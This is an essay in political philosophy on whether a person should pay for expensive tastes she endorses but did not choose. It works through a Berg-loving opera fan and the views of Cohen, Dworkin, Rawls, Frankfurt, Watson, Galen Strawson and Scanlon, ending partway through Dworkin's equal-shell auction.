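# Responsibility for preferences people endorse but did not choose

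## The question: who pays for a preference nobody chose

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy that asks how a society should share money, goods and opportunities. Much of the debate is about responsibility. When one person has less than others, or needs more, the cause seems to matter. A disability from birth seems to give others a reason to help that a loss at the races doesn't. Some preferences cost far more to satisfy than others, and it is harder to say whether other people should help pay for them, because people rarely choose what they love but also rarely want to stop loving it.

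Suppose a woman's parents played Alban Berg at home and took her to the opera from the age of six. Now forty, she looks forward to Berg more than anything else. Tickets are expensive because his operas need a large orchestra and draw a small audience. Her neighbour earns the same wage and loves be-bop, which he can hear for almost nothing at a bar down the road. She goes without far more often than he does, yet she would refuse a free and painless treatment that would leave her content with be-bop. The case adapts one from *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. He thought such a person would typically regret that her taste is expensive, but not that she has it.

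Should anyone else pay part of her ticket?

### Four questions about one taste

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of three related questions for an answer to this one.

On the face of it, the Berg lover did not choose her taste. A colleague who decided at thirty-five to become an opera lover, and who bought recordings and sat through long evenings until he liked them, did choose his. Carl Knight and Zofia Stemplowska, in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on responsibility and justice, call this kind of authorship "agent responsibility" and distinguish it from merely causing something. If a gust of wind throws a person against a window, her body breaks it, but she is not the author of the breakage. They add that philosophers disagree about whether authorship requires free choice, control, adequate information, or perhaps only carelessness where one should have paid attention.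 The Berg lover's case is therefore less simple than it looks, because although she decided nothing at six, she may have bought a season ticket at thirty and let the taste deepen.

*Does she endorse it?* A person endorses a preference if she identifies with it, meaning that she would not want to be without it. Endorsement depends on her present attitude to the preference, whereas choice depends on how the preference began or why it persists. The Berg lover's refusal of the treatment shows that she endorses hers. A smoker who wishes he had no desire for cigarettes does not endorse that desire, even if he freely took up smoking.

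A person has attributive responsibility for an attitude if it counts as her own, so that others can fairly judge her by it. Suppose a man's upbringing left him contemptuous of poor people. He never chose the contempt, but his acquaintances may still think worse of him for it, because it is his attitude and not something that merely happens to him. If they are right, he has attributive responsibility for it. Likewise, if people can fairly admire the Berg lover's ear for music or think her a snob, she has attributive responsibility for her taste.

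Whether a person should bear the cost of her preference is a question of consequential responsibility. She has this responsibility for a trait, a preference or a choice when the resulting costs are justly hers and not other people's. Someone who buys shares and sees them fall, for example, normally has consequential responsibility for the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* draws much the same distinction in the terms of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who contrasts attributive responsibility with "substantive" responsibility, meaning what people are required to do for one another. On the encyclopedia's account, substantive responsibility is what finally matters for distributive justice, though how people appraise each other may affect what they owe each other.

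A case in Huub Brouwer and Julien Kloeg (2025), *Luck egalitarianism*, helps to separate whether someone deserves credit or blame from whether they should pay. Agnes runs into a burning house to save her neighbour and is injured. She chose to go in and can take credit for her courage, but establishing that the act was fully her own doesn't settle whether she should pay for her treatment. Knight and Stemplowska stress that a judgment about who is owed what can differ from a judgment about who has behaved badly, and one can think the opera-loving colleague should buy his own tickets without thinking he has done anything wrong.

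### Brute luck, option luck and unchosen disadvantage

If the Berg lover did not choose her taste, she may seem unlucky. Whether that helps her depends on the kind of luck.

Philosophers in this debate use Ronald Dworkin's 1981 distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a gamble or risk the person could have avoided, such as winning a lottery. Brute luck is any other good or bad fortune, such as going blind from a genetic condition.

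The line is less sharp than the examples suggest, partly because people can often insure against bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a person could have bought suitable cover against blindness and declined, her blindness is still brute luck, but her being worse off than others reflects a gamble she took. Many cases also mix luck and choice. Suppose a farmer has two options, one with a 75 per cent chance of losing the crop to cold and the other with a 70 per cent chance of losing it to flood. The farmer can avoid either risk, but not both. If the farmer picks the first and loses everything to frost, the other option was hardly much better, and it would be odd to attribute the whole loss to the choice.

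Philosophers also disagree about what makes something luck. Brouwer and Kloeg divide the main accounts into choice-based ones, on which an outcome is brute luck if the person did not voluntarily choose it, and control-based ones, on which it is brute luck if the person did not control it. The two kinds of account usually classify ordinary accidents the same way, but they can classify tastes differently. The Berg lover never chose to love Berg, so on a choice-based account her taste looks like brute luck. But if she could school herself out of it with a year's effort, she has some control over whether she keeps it, and on a control-based account her luck is less obviously brute.

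A person can choose a taste without choosing what it costs. The encyclopedia describes someone who deliberately cultivates a liking for long leisure drives, reasonably expecting petrol to stay cheap, and then sees the price soar. It calls this "bad price luck". So we may need to ask whether she chose the cost as well as whether she chose the preference.

All this matters because of luck egalitarianism. Its central claim, as Brouwer and Kloeg state it, is that a person who is worse off than others suffers an injustice if she neither chose the disadvantage nor is at fault for it. For example, nobody chooses to be born with a serious illness, and it seems unfair that someone who is should also be poorer or more miserable than everyone else because of it. Luck egalitarians commonly conclude that governments should neutralise the effects of brute luck on people's shares and leave the effects of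 option luck alone.

Both halves of luck egalitarianism are disputed. Elizabeth Anderson, who coined the label in 1999 to attack the view, imagined paramedics leaving an uninsured driver to die because the crash was his own fault. Some luck egalitarians accept that such a driver has no claim in justice, some appeal to other values to soften the result, and some revise the view itself. Other critics object that people with bad brute luck might have to expose their failures to an official to get help. Dworkin, though often credited with founding luck egalitarianism, rejected the label.

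It is also unclear what luck egalitarians should say about the Berg lover. She is worse off than her neighbour because of a taste she did not choose, which sounds like the kind of disadvantage they object to. But she is glad to have the taste, and it is at least strange to call something a misfortune when the person who has it would fight to keep it. One could reply that the misfortune is the ticket price. One could also answer that everything people want has a price, and that having to pay it is not a misfortune.

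### Why equal welfare makes the question pressing

How much this matters in practice depends on what people are supposed to be equal in. If justice required only equal incomes, the Berg lover and her neighbour would already be equal, and there would be no problem. The problem arises if we think of income as only a means to something else.

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, rejects equality of welfare, the view that people should be equal in enjoyment or in the satisfaction of their preferences, but he first takes seriously the argument for it. Resources are valuable so far as they do something for the people who have them, so equalising bank balances while ignoring what the money does for people's lives would confuse means with ends. A society that followed equality of welfare would transfer resources until no further transfer could make people more equal in welfare.

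"Welfare" here can mean either enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. Enjoyment is meant broadly and includes any state of mind worth having for its own sake. Dworkin points out that "pleasure" is a poor word for what people get from a harrowing play, and the Berg lover would agree. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not she knows it. If someone wants a distant forest to survive and it does, her preference is satisfied even if she never learns of it and gets no enjoyment from it. Dworkin separates preferences of this kind from preferences about a person's own life and from preferences about how much other people should have, because a defender of equal welfare has to say which of them count.

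On either reading, an expensive taste is a preference whose holder needs more resources than others to reach the same level of welfare. It need not be a taste for luxuries such as caviar. Cohen gives the example of people with an expensive taste for warmth, who feel the cold badly and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as everyone else.

Equality of welfare gives more money to people with more expensive tastes. Suppose the Berg lover and her neighbour have £120 between them to spend on music, each unit of enjoyment costs her £3 and him £1, and nothing else affects their welfare. If they split the money evenly, she gets 20 units and he gets 60. To make them equal, she must have £90 and he £30, which gives each of them 30 units. If she then develops a liking for grander productions, at £5 a unit, equality requires £100 for her and £20 for him, which gives each of them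 20. He has lost a third of his enjoyment only because her tastes changed.

Dworkin illustrates the same difficulty with a family. A fairly wealthy man is drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to enter politics and needs a lot of money to do so, one is a poet with humble needs, and one is a sculptor who works in expensive materials. To make them equal in welfare, he must leave them different amounts. Most people would think it right to leave extra money to the blind child, and that is a large part of what makes equality of welfare attractive. Dworkin expects most people to resist doing the same for the playboy. The politician and the sculptor seem to fall in between. At this stage Dworkin is relying on readers' reactions to the cases, and he has not yet given a reader who feels differently about the playboy a reason to change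 her mind.

The objection from expensive tastes challenges the ideal of equal welfare itself. The complaint is that the neighbour who gives up £40 so that someone else can enjoy grander opera is not being treated as an equal. Equality of welfare also faces many practical objections, such as that officials would have to find out how happy everybody was. Cohen imagines a caller from the Ministry of Equality asking whether one is, by any chance, unusually happy today. But such difficulties are a reason to pursue equal welfare less zealously, and do not show that people should be equal in something else.

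John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for much of this debate, considered a similar pair: one person content with milk, bread and beans, and another distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He held that citizens have some part in forming their preferences, so it is unfair for those with modest tastes to have less in order to spare others the results of their "lack of foresight or self-discipline". That reasoning fits someone who trained his palate knowing what wine costs, but it fits the Berg lover poorly, since a child of six doesn't lack foresight because she likes what her parents play. Cohen also asks why people who have only *some* part in forming their tastes should bear the whole cost.

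A defender of equal welfare might try to keep the blind child's extra share and drop the playboy's. Dworkin describes two ways to do this. The defender could equalise welfare in general but ignore differences from certain sources, such as a taste in drink, or could correct only for differences from certain sources, such as disability. Either way, the defender has to list the sources and justify the list.

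The same problem arises when developers train a machine to satisfy the preferences that many people state, either by saying what they want or by saying which of two outputs is better. When the machine cannot satisfy everyone equally well, the developers have to decide, if only by default, whether it should do more for people whose preferences are harder to satisfy or leave them less satisfied, and whether it matters how they came by those preferences.

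Blindness and a taste for champagne might be treated differently for two reasons. The blind child did not choose to be blind, while the playboy may well have chosen his way of life. The child would also presumably rather see, while the playboy has no wish to lose his taste for champagne. Since choice and endorsement both distinguish these cases, nobody has to say which one justifies the difference. The Berg lover did not choose her taste but would not give it up, so in her case the two reasons conflict. Dworkin came to hold that people should bear the cost of the preferences they identify with, which would leave her to buy her own ticket. Cohen held that people should bear only the costs that reflect their choices, which would give her a claim to some help paying for it.

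## Whether endorsing a trait makes a person responsible for it

If the Berg lover should pay for her own ticket because she identifies with her taste, then identifying with something must affect who is responsible for it. Harry Frankfurt worked out how it might while investigating what it is to have a free will and when people are morally responsible for what they do. His paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) and the best-known objection to it both appear in Gary Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982).

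### Wanting to want something

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, as when a smoker wants to lose his desire for cigarettes. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act the person's will. He uses "second-order volition" for wanting a particular first-order desire to be one's will. A man who is curious about addiction may want to feel a craving for heroin without wanting to act on it, in which case he has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition.

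Frankfurt thought second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He called a creature without them a "wanton". Small children, non-human animals and perhaps some adults are wantons. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

He illustrated the account with three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and all give in to it. The unwilling addict hates the craving and always struggles against it in vain. He wants his desire to refrain to win, and siding with that desire makes it more truly his own, so he can sensibly complain that he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict may feel both the craving and an aversion, but has no preference about which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

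The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Frankfurt nevertheless concluded that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, since he acts on the craving both because he is addicted and because he wants to act on it. Scanlon observes that the addict acts from a desire he wants to act on only by coincidence. For Frankfurt, this does not undermine the addict's responsibility, because he has the will he wants and it is irrelevant whether he could have had a different one.

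The Berg lover is a milder case. Even if she could not get rid of her taste, she wants it to determine how she spends her evenings.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, lectures given in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) extended the idea from actions to character. He held that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, which they do by identifying with some of their attitudes and dispositions, however they came to have them. He rejected Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that their own voluntary acts formed them. On Frankfurt's view, people can also stop being responsible for having a trait. If the colleague who trained himself to love opera at thirty-five comes to despise the taste at fifty and struggles conscientiously against it, he remains responsible for having brought it about, but not for still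 having it.

Some of what goes on in a person's mind is not hers in the relevant sense. Frankfurt imagines a father who has a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is literally his, but he recoils from it. Frankfurt denies that it gives the father even a weak reason to act, and compares such desires to bodily twitches.

In these lectures, Frankfurt treats identifying with a desire as the default condition, which people usually don't notice they are in. He even counts accepting a desire "in weary resignation" as identifying with it. That is weaker than endorsement, because a man can be resigned to his love of expensive wine and still be ready to take a free cure. Whether he would take the cure matters in the debate about who pays, so the argument below concerns only endorsed preferences.

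### The argument in premises

Frankfurt does not number his steps, but the argument is roughly this:

1. A desire that a person identifies with is her own (the ownership premise).
2. A person is responsible for the desires that are her own (the responsibility premise).
3. So a person is responsible for the desires she identifies with, whether or not she chose them.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, neither of which mentions choice. Critics of the ownership premise ask why a person's attitude to a desire should settle whether the desire is hers, and whether the attitude still counts if someone else implanted it. The main challenge to the responsibility premise is that nobody made herself, so nobody is responsible for what she finds in herself. Another worry is that the conclusion may not use "responsible" in the sense needed to decide how to divide a bill.

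### Why should a second-order desire have the last word?

Watson raised the classic objection in *Free Agency* (1975): a second-order volition is just another desire. If two of a person's desires conflict and she forms a third desire about which should win, she now has three competing desires, and it isn't obvious why the third should be more her own than the other two. She might be a wanton about her second-order desires, caring no more about them than the wanton addict cares about his craving. Requiring a third-order desire to support the second-order one would raise the same question again, and so on without end.

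Frankfurt anticipated the regress. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson found this reply either lame or self-defeating. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to go any higher, stopping there is arbitrary. If it is something more, the commitment itself makes the desire the person's own, and the hierarchy of desires isn't needed. The philosopher Adrian Piper similarly objected that a person can't simply decide whether any questions remain, and that lacking the stamina to ask them gives no authority to the desire at which the person happened to stop.

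Watson instead separated valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees no value in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. She can reject any one of them, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps. The regress stops because she can't step back from all of them at once, as she would have no standpoint left.

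On Watson's account, an upbringing can leave someone with attitudes that are not his values. His example is a man who has learned to think that divorce should always be avoided, and who still recoils from it although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. The Berg lover, by contrast, thinks the music is worth her time. For Watson, this judgment makes the taste hers, whether or not she has ever formed a desire about her desires.

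Watson's account has its own trouble with tastes. Someone may love trashy thrillers, think them worthless, and have no wish to stop reading them. It would be odd to deny that the taste is his own. Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people sometimes wholeheartedly pursue things they don't judge best.

Frankfurt answered Watson twice, and Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces the changes. In the first answer, Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and compared reflection to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the sum forever, but she can stop without being arbitrary if she has no reason to expect a different result. Likewise, a person can stop reflecting on her desires when she finds no conflict and expects none. This is better than the 1971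 reply because the absence of conflict gives her a reason to stop.

His second answer, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), dropped the emphasis on deciding. A person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that nothing in her inclines her to change her condition. Satisfaction is not a further desire or judgment, so it does not itself need to be endorsed.

That ends the regress but may make identification too easy. Michael Bratman objected that a person might be satisfied in this sense only because she is depressed or exhausted. Peeters argues that mere satisfaction fits badly with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. James Stacey Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that the analysis fails because it relies on the attitudes of the person whose identification is in question.

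Another criticism concerns the desires that people disown. David Velleman, whose argument Peeters takes up, compared identification, in Frankfurt's sense, with the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The patient acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, and Velleman suggests that this made him ill. If that is right, the hatred was his even though he disowned it. This counts against the claim that *only* the desires people identify with are theirs. The ownership premise is the converse claim, that whatever people identify with is theirs, and its defenders can accept that people also own desires they disown.

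Frankfurt and Watson disagree about what makes a trait a person's own, and neither gives a fully satisfactory account. But their accounts agree about the Berg lover, who wants to love Berg, thinks the music is worth hearing, and has no inclination to change.

### Endorsements that somebody else implanted

Someone else could engineer a person's contentment. In the introduction to his collection, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to like their lot, might also have effective second-order volitions. He thinks brainwashing requires a different treatment from compulsion, and he admits that this applies to his own theory too, since a thorough brainwasher would supply values as well as desires.

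Alfred Mele gave the problem its best-known form in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his example, Ann is an extremely industrious philosopher who values her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but more easygoing. Their dean, who wants more publications, hires brainwashers to find out what motivates Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on this devotion, and endorses it. Ann and Beth now have the same values arranged in the same way. Mele thinks Ann governs herself in this part of her life and Beth does not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's own capacities for controlling what she thinks and values. If he is right, no account based only on a person's present attitudes can fully explain whether she governs herself.

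Several philosophers have tried to say what kind of history a preference needs. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that a desire is autonomous if, when the person attended to how it developed, she did not resist that process, or if she would not have resisted had she attended to it, provided that nothing was impairing her capacity to reflect and she is not deceiving herself. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus instead on the mechanism in a person that produces her actions. It must respond suitably to reasons and be her own. It becomes her own as she grows up and comes to see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly praise or blame. A mechanism that a neuroscientist had just installed would not be her own.

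None of these conditions requires a person to have chosen the desire. The Berg lover didn't choose to like Berg, but her parents did no more than play records and buy tickets, and she probably wouldn't object if she learned how she acquired the taste. A historical condition therefore weakens the ownership premise without removing it. Identifying with a desire makes it one's own if one acquired it in an acceptable way, which need not involve choosing it.

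Manipulation is hard to distinguish from upbringing. A child of six has few settled values and little capacity for critical reflection, so there is little for her parents to bypass. If that excuses the parents who play Berg, it also seems to excuse parents who drill their child in a cult. Making the condition strict enough to rule out the cult upbringing risks ruling out the musical one too. Christman's test also has a problem, since a well-indoctrinated adult may sincerely approve of her indoctrination. He has to show that it damaged her ability to reflect, but it may only have given her strange premises to reason from.

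Frankfurt continued to hold that responsibility depends on the present structure of a person's will. He argued that circumstances people do not control shape everyone, and that it makes no difference whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's plans. In a 2002 reply to Fischer, he accepted that a manipulator could give someone a new character, and that this person would then be morally responsible for actions that came from it.

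A footnote in Frankfurt's 1971 paper makes this less harsh than it sounds. Suppose a villain has deliberately turned someone into a willing addict. Frankfurt suggests that both may be *fully* responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is *solely* responsible. He compares them to two people who, unknown to each other, flick two switches at the same instant, when either switch would have turned on the light. Each is fully responsible for the light coming on. If the villain should also pay for the addict's treatment, as seems natural, then a person can be fully responsible for acting on a desire while someone else owes the costs.

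In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* (2010), Andy Taylor argues that neither Frankfurt's identification nor Fischer and Ravizza's control is sufficient for responsibility. Frankfurt's view is hard to accept about Beth on the first morning, when praising her diligence would seem absurd. It is easier to accept ten years later, after she has had many chances to reconsider and has carried on. But a defender of historical conditions can reply that those ten years are part of her history, so her responsibility may still depend on that history.

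### Nobody made herself

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) challenges the responsibility premise more broadly by arguing that nobody is truly responsible for anything. His Basic Argument starts from the claim that people do what they do because of the way they are. To be truly responsible for what she does, a person must therefore be truly responsible for the way she is, at least in some mental respects. This requires her to have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about. But she could only make that choice in light of preferences and values she already had, and to be responsible for the choice, she would have to be responsible for those too. She would therefore have to have chosen them in light of still earlier ones, and so on, which would require an infinite series of choices that nobody can complete.

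Watson's regress goes to ever higher-order desires, whereas Strawson's goes back through a person's life to her genes and early childhood. Strawson doesn't deny that people can change themselves. The Berg lover might train herself to stop liking Berg, but whether she tries, and how far she succeeds, depends on what she is already like.

It doesn't help to suppose that some of the causes are random. Scanlon (1988) argues in *The Significance of Choice* that the falsity of determinism would matter to morality only if something other than chance physical events took the place of deterministic causes.

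Robert Kane, whom Strawson discusses, thinks that people make themselves through hard choices, when they struggle between duty and inclination and the outcome is not fixed in advance. Strawson replies that if the outcome is partly a matter of chance, the person who struggles successfully is merely lucky. Kane's theory also fits tastes poorly, because few people come to love music through a moral struggle.

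Frankfurt thinks people take responsibility for a trait by identifying with it. Strawson agrees that most people identify with most of their character, and that this gives them a vague sense of being in control of how they are and answerable for it. But he thinks this sense is like that of people who had made themselves, which they didn't. He takes it as evidence that they implicitly believe responsibility requires self-creation.

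Compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do, deny that being responsible for an action requires being responsible for oneself. On their view, a person is responsible for an action if she does it free from certain constraints, such as threats, compulsions and post-hypnotic commands. How she became the kind of person who does such things does not matter. Frankfurt saw only "an innocuous appearance of paradox" in the idea that forces beyond people's control determine who has free will.

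Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* gave compatibilists a different argument. People resent an injury or feel grateful for a kindness because of the ill will or goodwill it expresses. They give up these attitudes when they learn that someone is deranged or too young for ordinary adult relationships, but not merely because they learn that his behaviour had causes. Determinism does not imply that everyone is deranged or a child, so it gives no reason to abandon these attitudes altogether.

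Galen Strawson thinks compatibilists are discussing a different kind of responsibility from the one at issue. By "true" responsibility he means the kind that would make it at least intelligible for God to justly punish some people with eternal torment in hell and reward others with eternal bliss. He argues that nobody could deserve hell for a character she didn't make. Many compatibilists agree, but add that a kind of responsibility nobody could have is not worth worrying about. Strawson replies that it is the kind most people believe in.

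In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Robert Hartman argues that common sense supports Strawson's self-creation requirement in some places and contradicts it in others. Strawson himself notes a strong tendency to think that being fully aware of one's options is enough for responsibility, whatever the origin of one's character. He regards this as a mistake, but someone who appeals to common opinion to support a premise can't easily dismiss it when it contradicts that premise.

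Strawson's argument does less to settle who should pay than it first appears to. We can ask the Berg lover to buy her own ticket without supposing that she could deserve hell. The argument also applies to choices as much as to endorsements. The colleague who set out to love opera at thirty-five did so because of ambitions and curiosity that he hadn't chosen either. If the Berg lover is excused because she didn't create herself, so is he. Strawson therefore gives no reason to make people pay for what they choose but not for what they merely endorse. Cohen, whose view depends on choice, acknowledged that it left him entangled in the problem of free will.

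### Two things "responsible" can mean

Even if the argument holds up, it matters what sort of responsibility it establishes. In ordinary speech, having a responsibility often means having an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* sets that sense aside and discusses whether people are related to their actions in the right way for others to hold them accountable. Frankfurt, Watson and Strawson are all arguing about that relation, not about obligations such as having to pay a bill.

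In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon separates attributive responsibility, which he calls "attributability", from consequential responsibility, which he calls "substantive responsibility". On his account, attributability does not require choice. People rarely choose their beliefs or their contempt for others, but these attitudes reflect their judgments about what there is reason to think or feel, so it is fair to ask people to defend or abandon them. Scanlon thus reaches much the same result as Frankfurt, but relies on a person's judgments rather than second-order desires.

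Choice matters much more to substantive responsibility, and Scanlon uses an example to explain why. Town officials must dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer, knowing that some of it will get into the air. They fence off the area and warn everyone to stay away. One resident hears the warning, goes to look out of curiosity, and falls ill. If the officials did enough, he may have no complaint against them. Scanlon thinks the important reason is that they gave him a good opportunity to avoid the harm, while a common explanation is that he gave up his complaint by choosing to take the risk. Scanlon treats whether the resident deserves blame for being curious as a separate question.

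Alex Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, connects this with the widely shared judgment that it is more urgent to prevent harms people cannot avoid by choosing sensibly than harms they can. Scanlon explains this judgment by saying that opportunities to choose are valuable to people, though they can also be worth very little. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who has to install a software update and clicks "Agree" on terms she has no time to read. She chose to click, but if the terms included a ruinous charge, it would be fair to ask how good a chance she had to avoid it before insisting that she pay.

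A person can therefore be responsible for a trait, in the sense that it is her own, without being responsible for bearing its costs. A widow doesn't choose her grief, but she would be horrified by a pill that removed it. The grief is her own on any theory discussed above, and people who knew the marriage may admire her for it. It also keeps her from working for a month. Many employers give bereaved staff paid leave, and doing so doesn't imply that the grief isn't their own.

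People can also bear costs for things that reveal nothing about them. A man who slips in a shop through no fault of his own and breaks a vase may reasonably offer to pay for it, although he shouldn't be criticised for the accident.

David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three senses of responsibility rather than two. Roughly, an attitude is attributable to someone if it expresses her character, she is answerable for it if others can ask for her reasons, and she is accountable for it if others can hold her to moral demands and blame her for falling short. He objects that Scanlon conflates attributability with answerability and ignores the importance of accountability. The difference between the first two may well matter for tastes, since a person can be fond of aniseed without having any reasons to give. But accountability in this sense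 is about blame for wrongdoing, and the Berg lover has done nothing wrong, so adding accountability does not determine who should buy the ticket.

Frankfurt's argument is most plausible if "responsible" means attributively responsible. On that reading, the argument may well be sound, and it supports the conclusion that people may judge the Berg lover by her taste although she never chose it. The conclusion that she should pay for it requires a further premise, that people should bear the costs of the attitudes that are their own, which Frankfurt's theory doesn't provide. Frankfurt says that a person who identifies with a desire gives it a place in the order of her preferences and priorities. That order affects what she has reason to spend her money on, but it doesn't determine how much money she should have.

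Dworkin defends a version of the further premise and Cohen rejects it. The widow's case suggests that the premise needs exceptions, but someone who accepts paid leave for grief need not accept subsidies for opera. Almost everyone expects to be bereaved at some point, so people have a reason to share the cost of grief that doesn't apply to a taste for Berg. This distinction is reasonable, and it doesn't rely on the fact that the widow and the Berg lover both identify with what they feel.

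## Dworkin: people bear the cost of preferences they identify with

John Rawls thought people should pay for their own expensive tastes because they can take responsibility for their ends, the aims and preferences around which they arrange their lives. On his theory, justice depends on people's shares of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which are useful whatever a person wants from life. It doesn't depend on how much satisfaction they get from these goods, so an expensive taste doesn't entitle anyone to a higher income. In a 1982 passage that Cohen quotes, Rawls says that people who object to this seem to regard citizens as "passive carriers of desires".

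Cohen thinks this fits badly with Rawls's doubts about rewarding effort. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that how hard a person will try depends partly on her natural abilities and the alternatives open to her. Since nobody can separate this good fortune from her own striving, he concludes that it is impracticable to reward people for what they deserve. Suppose a woman is half responsible for both her effort and her taste in wine. Rawls would give her no reward for her effort because nobody can measure her part in it, yet he would have her pay the full price of the wine despite the same difficulty. Cohen points out that the difficulty of measuring deserving effort hardly justifies giving it no reward at all.

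Robert Nozick read Rawls more harshly. He took Rawls to be saying that circumstances wholly determine how hard people work, and complained that this was an odd foundation for a theory of human dignity. Cohen thinks Nozick misread the passage, but on either reading, Rawls's remarks about effort are hard to reconcile with his remarks about taste.

The inconsistency arises because Rawls appeals to people's control over their preferences. Cohen mentions that in a 1986 paper Rawls put less weight on control and more on the idea that it is appropriate to hold people accountable for their tastes. That avoids the inconsistency, but Rawls must still explain why holding them accountable is appropriate. Dworkin's explanation does not rely on control.

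### Louis, Jude and the idea of a fair share

Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. In Cohen's account, Louis schooled himself into this taste rather than just getting stuck with it. Equality of welfare would require everyone else to give up some of their own welfare to pay for his dinners. Most egalitarians would not criticise Louis for developing the taste, but they would not want to finance it.

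Dworkin thinks we refuse Louis extra resources because we believe he would be taking more than his fair share. To believe this, we must already have some idea of a fair share that doesn't depend on how much welfare people get from it. Dworkin accepts that Louis had a choice, but he doesn't think this more obvious reason explains the refusal.

He supports this with the case of Jude, who needs only £50 a week to reach an average level of welfare, while most people need £100. Jude reads Hemingway, cultivates a desire to watch bullfights, and now needs £70. If people should bear the full cost of every taste they choose to develop, Jude should stay on £50. But it seems harsh to keep him on half of what others have because he once wanted so little. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, explains that Dworkin raised the case to cast doubt on the importance of choice. Louis and Jude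 both deliberately made their lives more expensive, but Louis wants more money than other people have and Jude wants less. Cohen agrees that Jude should be able to go to Spain for the bullfights, though he thinks Jude could reasonably accept a little less than the normal income because he gets so much welfare from money.

Dworkin also argues that people's judgments about how well their lives are going cannot themselves determine what a fair share is. He imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources and similar health, success at work and day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is full of value, so he rates his life highly. Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, thinks such a life is mostly failure, so she gives hers a low rating. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer money from Jack to Jill, because they differ in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable, not in how their lives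 are actually going.

A better comparison would ask how much each of them can reasonably regret. Nobody can reasonably regret missing the life that an unfairly large share of the world's wealth would have bought, so we need to know what share is fair before we can tell which regrets are reasonable. Suppose we call an equal share of resources fair, find that Jill still has more to regret than Jack, and transfer money to her. Jill then has more than the share we called fair, and Jack can complain that he has less.

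This is a strong argument against redistributing money according to how people rate their own lives, but a weaker one for the view that resources are the right thing to equalise. Cohen replies that even if we need an independent theory of fair shares, shares could be fair under that theory when they give people equal opportunities for welfare. Dworkin admitted he could not prove that nobody would find a suitable measure of success.

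### An auction with equal bidding power

An equal share of resources is hard to define because people want different things. The same bundle of land, food and tools for everyone would suit almost nobody. If we instead gave people whatever they needed to carry out their plans, those with grand plans would get more, leaving less for everyone else. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the second of Dworkin's 1981 papers, describes his solution as an attempt to take account of both what a person wants and what others would have done with the same resources.

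Dworkin imagines people starting afresh on a desert island where nobody owns anything. Everyone gets the same number of shells, which are useful only for bidding, and bids for whatever is on the island. According to *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to run the auction again.

The result should pass what Dworkin calls the envy test, which a distribution passes if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of resources than their own. Everyone had the same number of shells and faced the same prices, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. The test concerns preferences between bundles, so a castaway's bitter envy of another's good looks does not affect it. The *Editors' Note* to an essay by the economist Hal Varian traces the idea of "envy-free" allocation to Varian and Duncan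 Foley. *Reformulating Equality of Resources* (Arnsperger 2008) notes that economists call the outcome of such an auction a competitive equilibrium from equal split.

Suppose three castaways, A, B and C, each have 100 shells to bid for an island's 10 units of land and 10 units of fruit trees. A and B want only land, and C wants only trees. A and B bid 200 shells between them for the land, so it costs 20 shells a unit and they get 5 units each. C buys all 10 units of trees for 100 shells, or 10 shells a unit. C has twice as many units as A or B, but they have no use for trees and C has no use for land, so nobody would swap.

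Now suppose C loses interest in trees and wants only land. The three castaways bid 300 shells for the same 10 units, so the price rises to 30 shells a unit and each of them gets 3⅓ units. A has a third less land than before, despite having done nothing. On Dworkin's view, A still has no complaint in justice, because C is bidding with the same 100 shells as everyone else.

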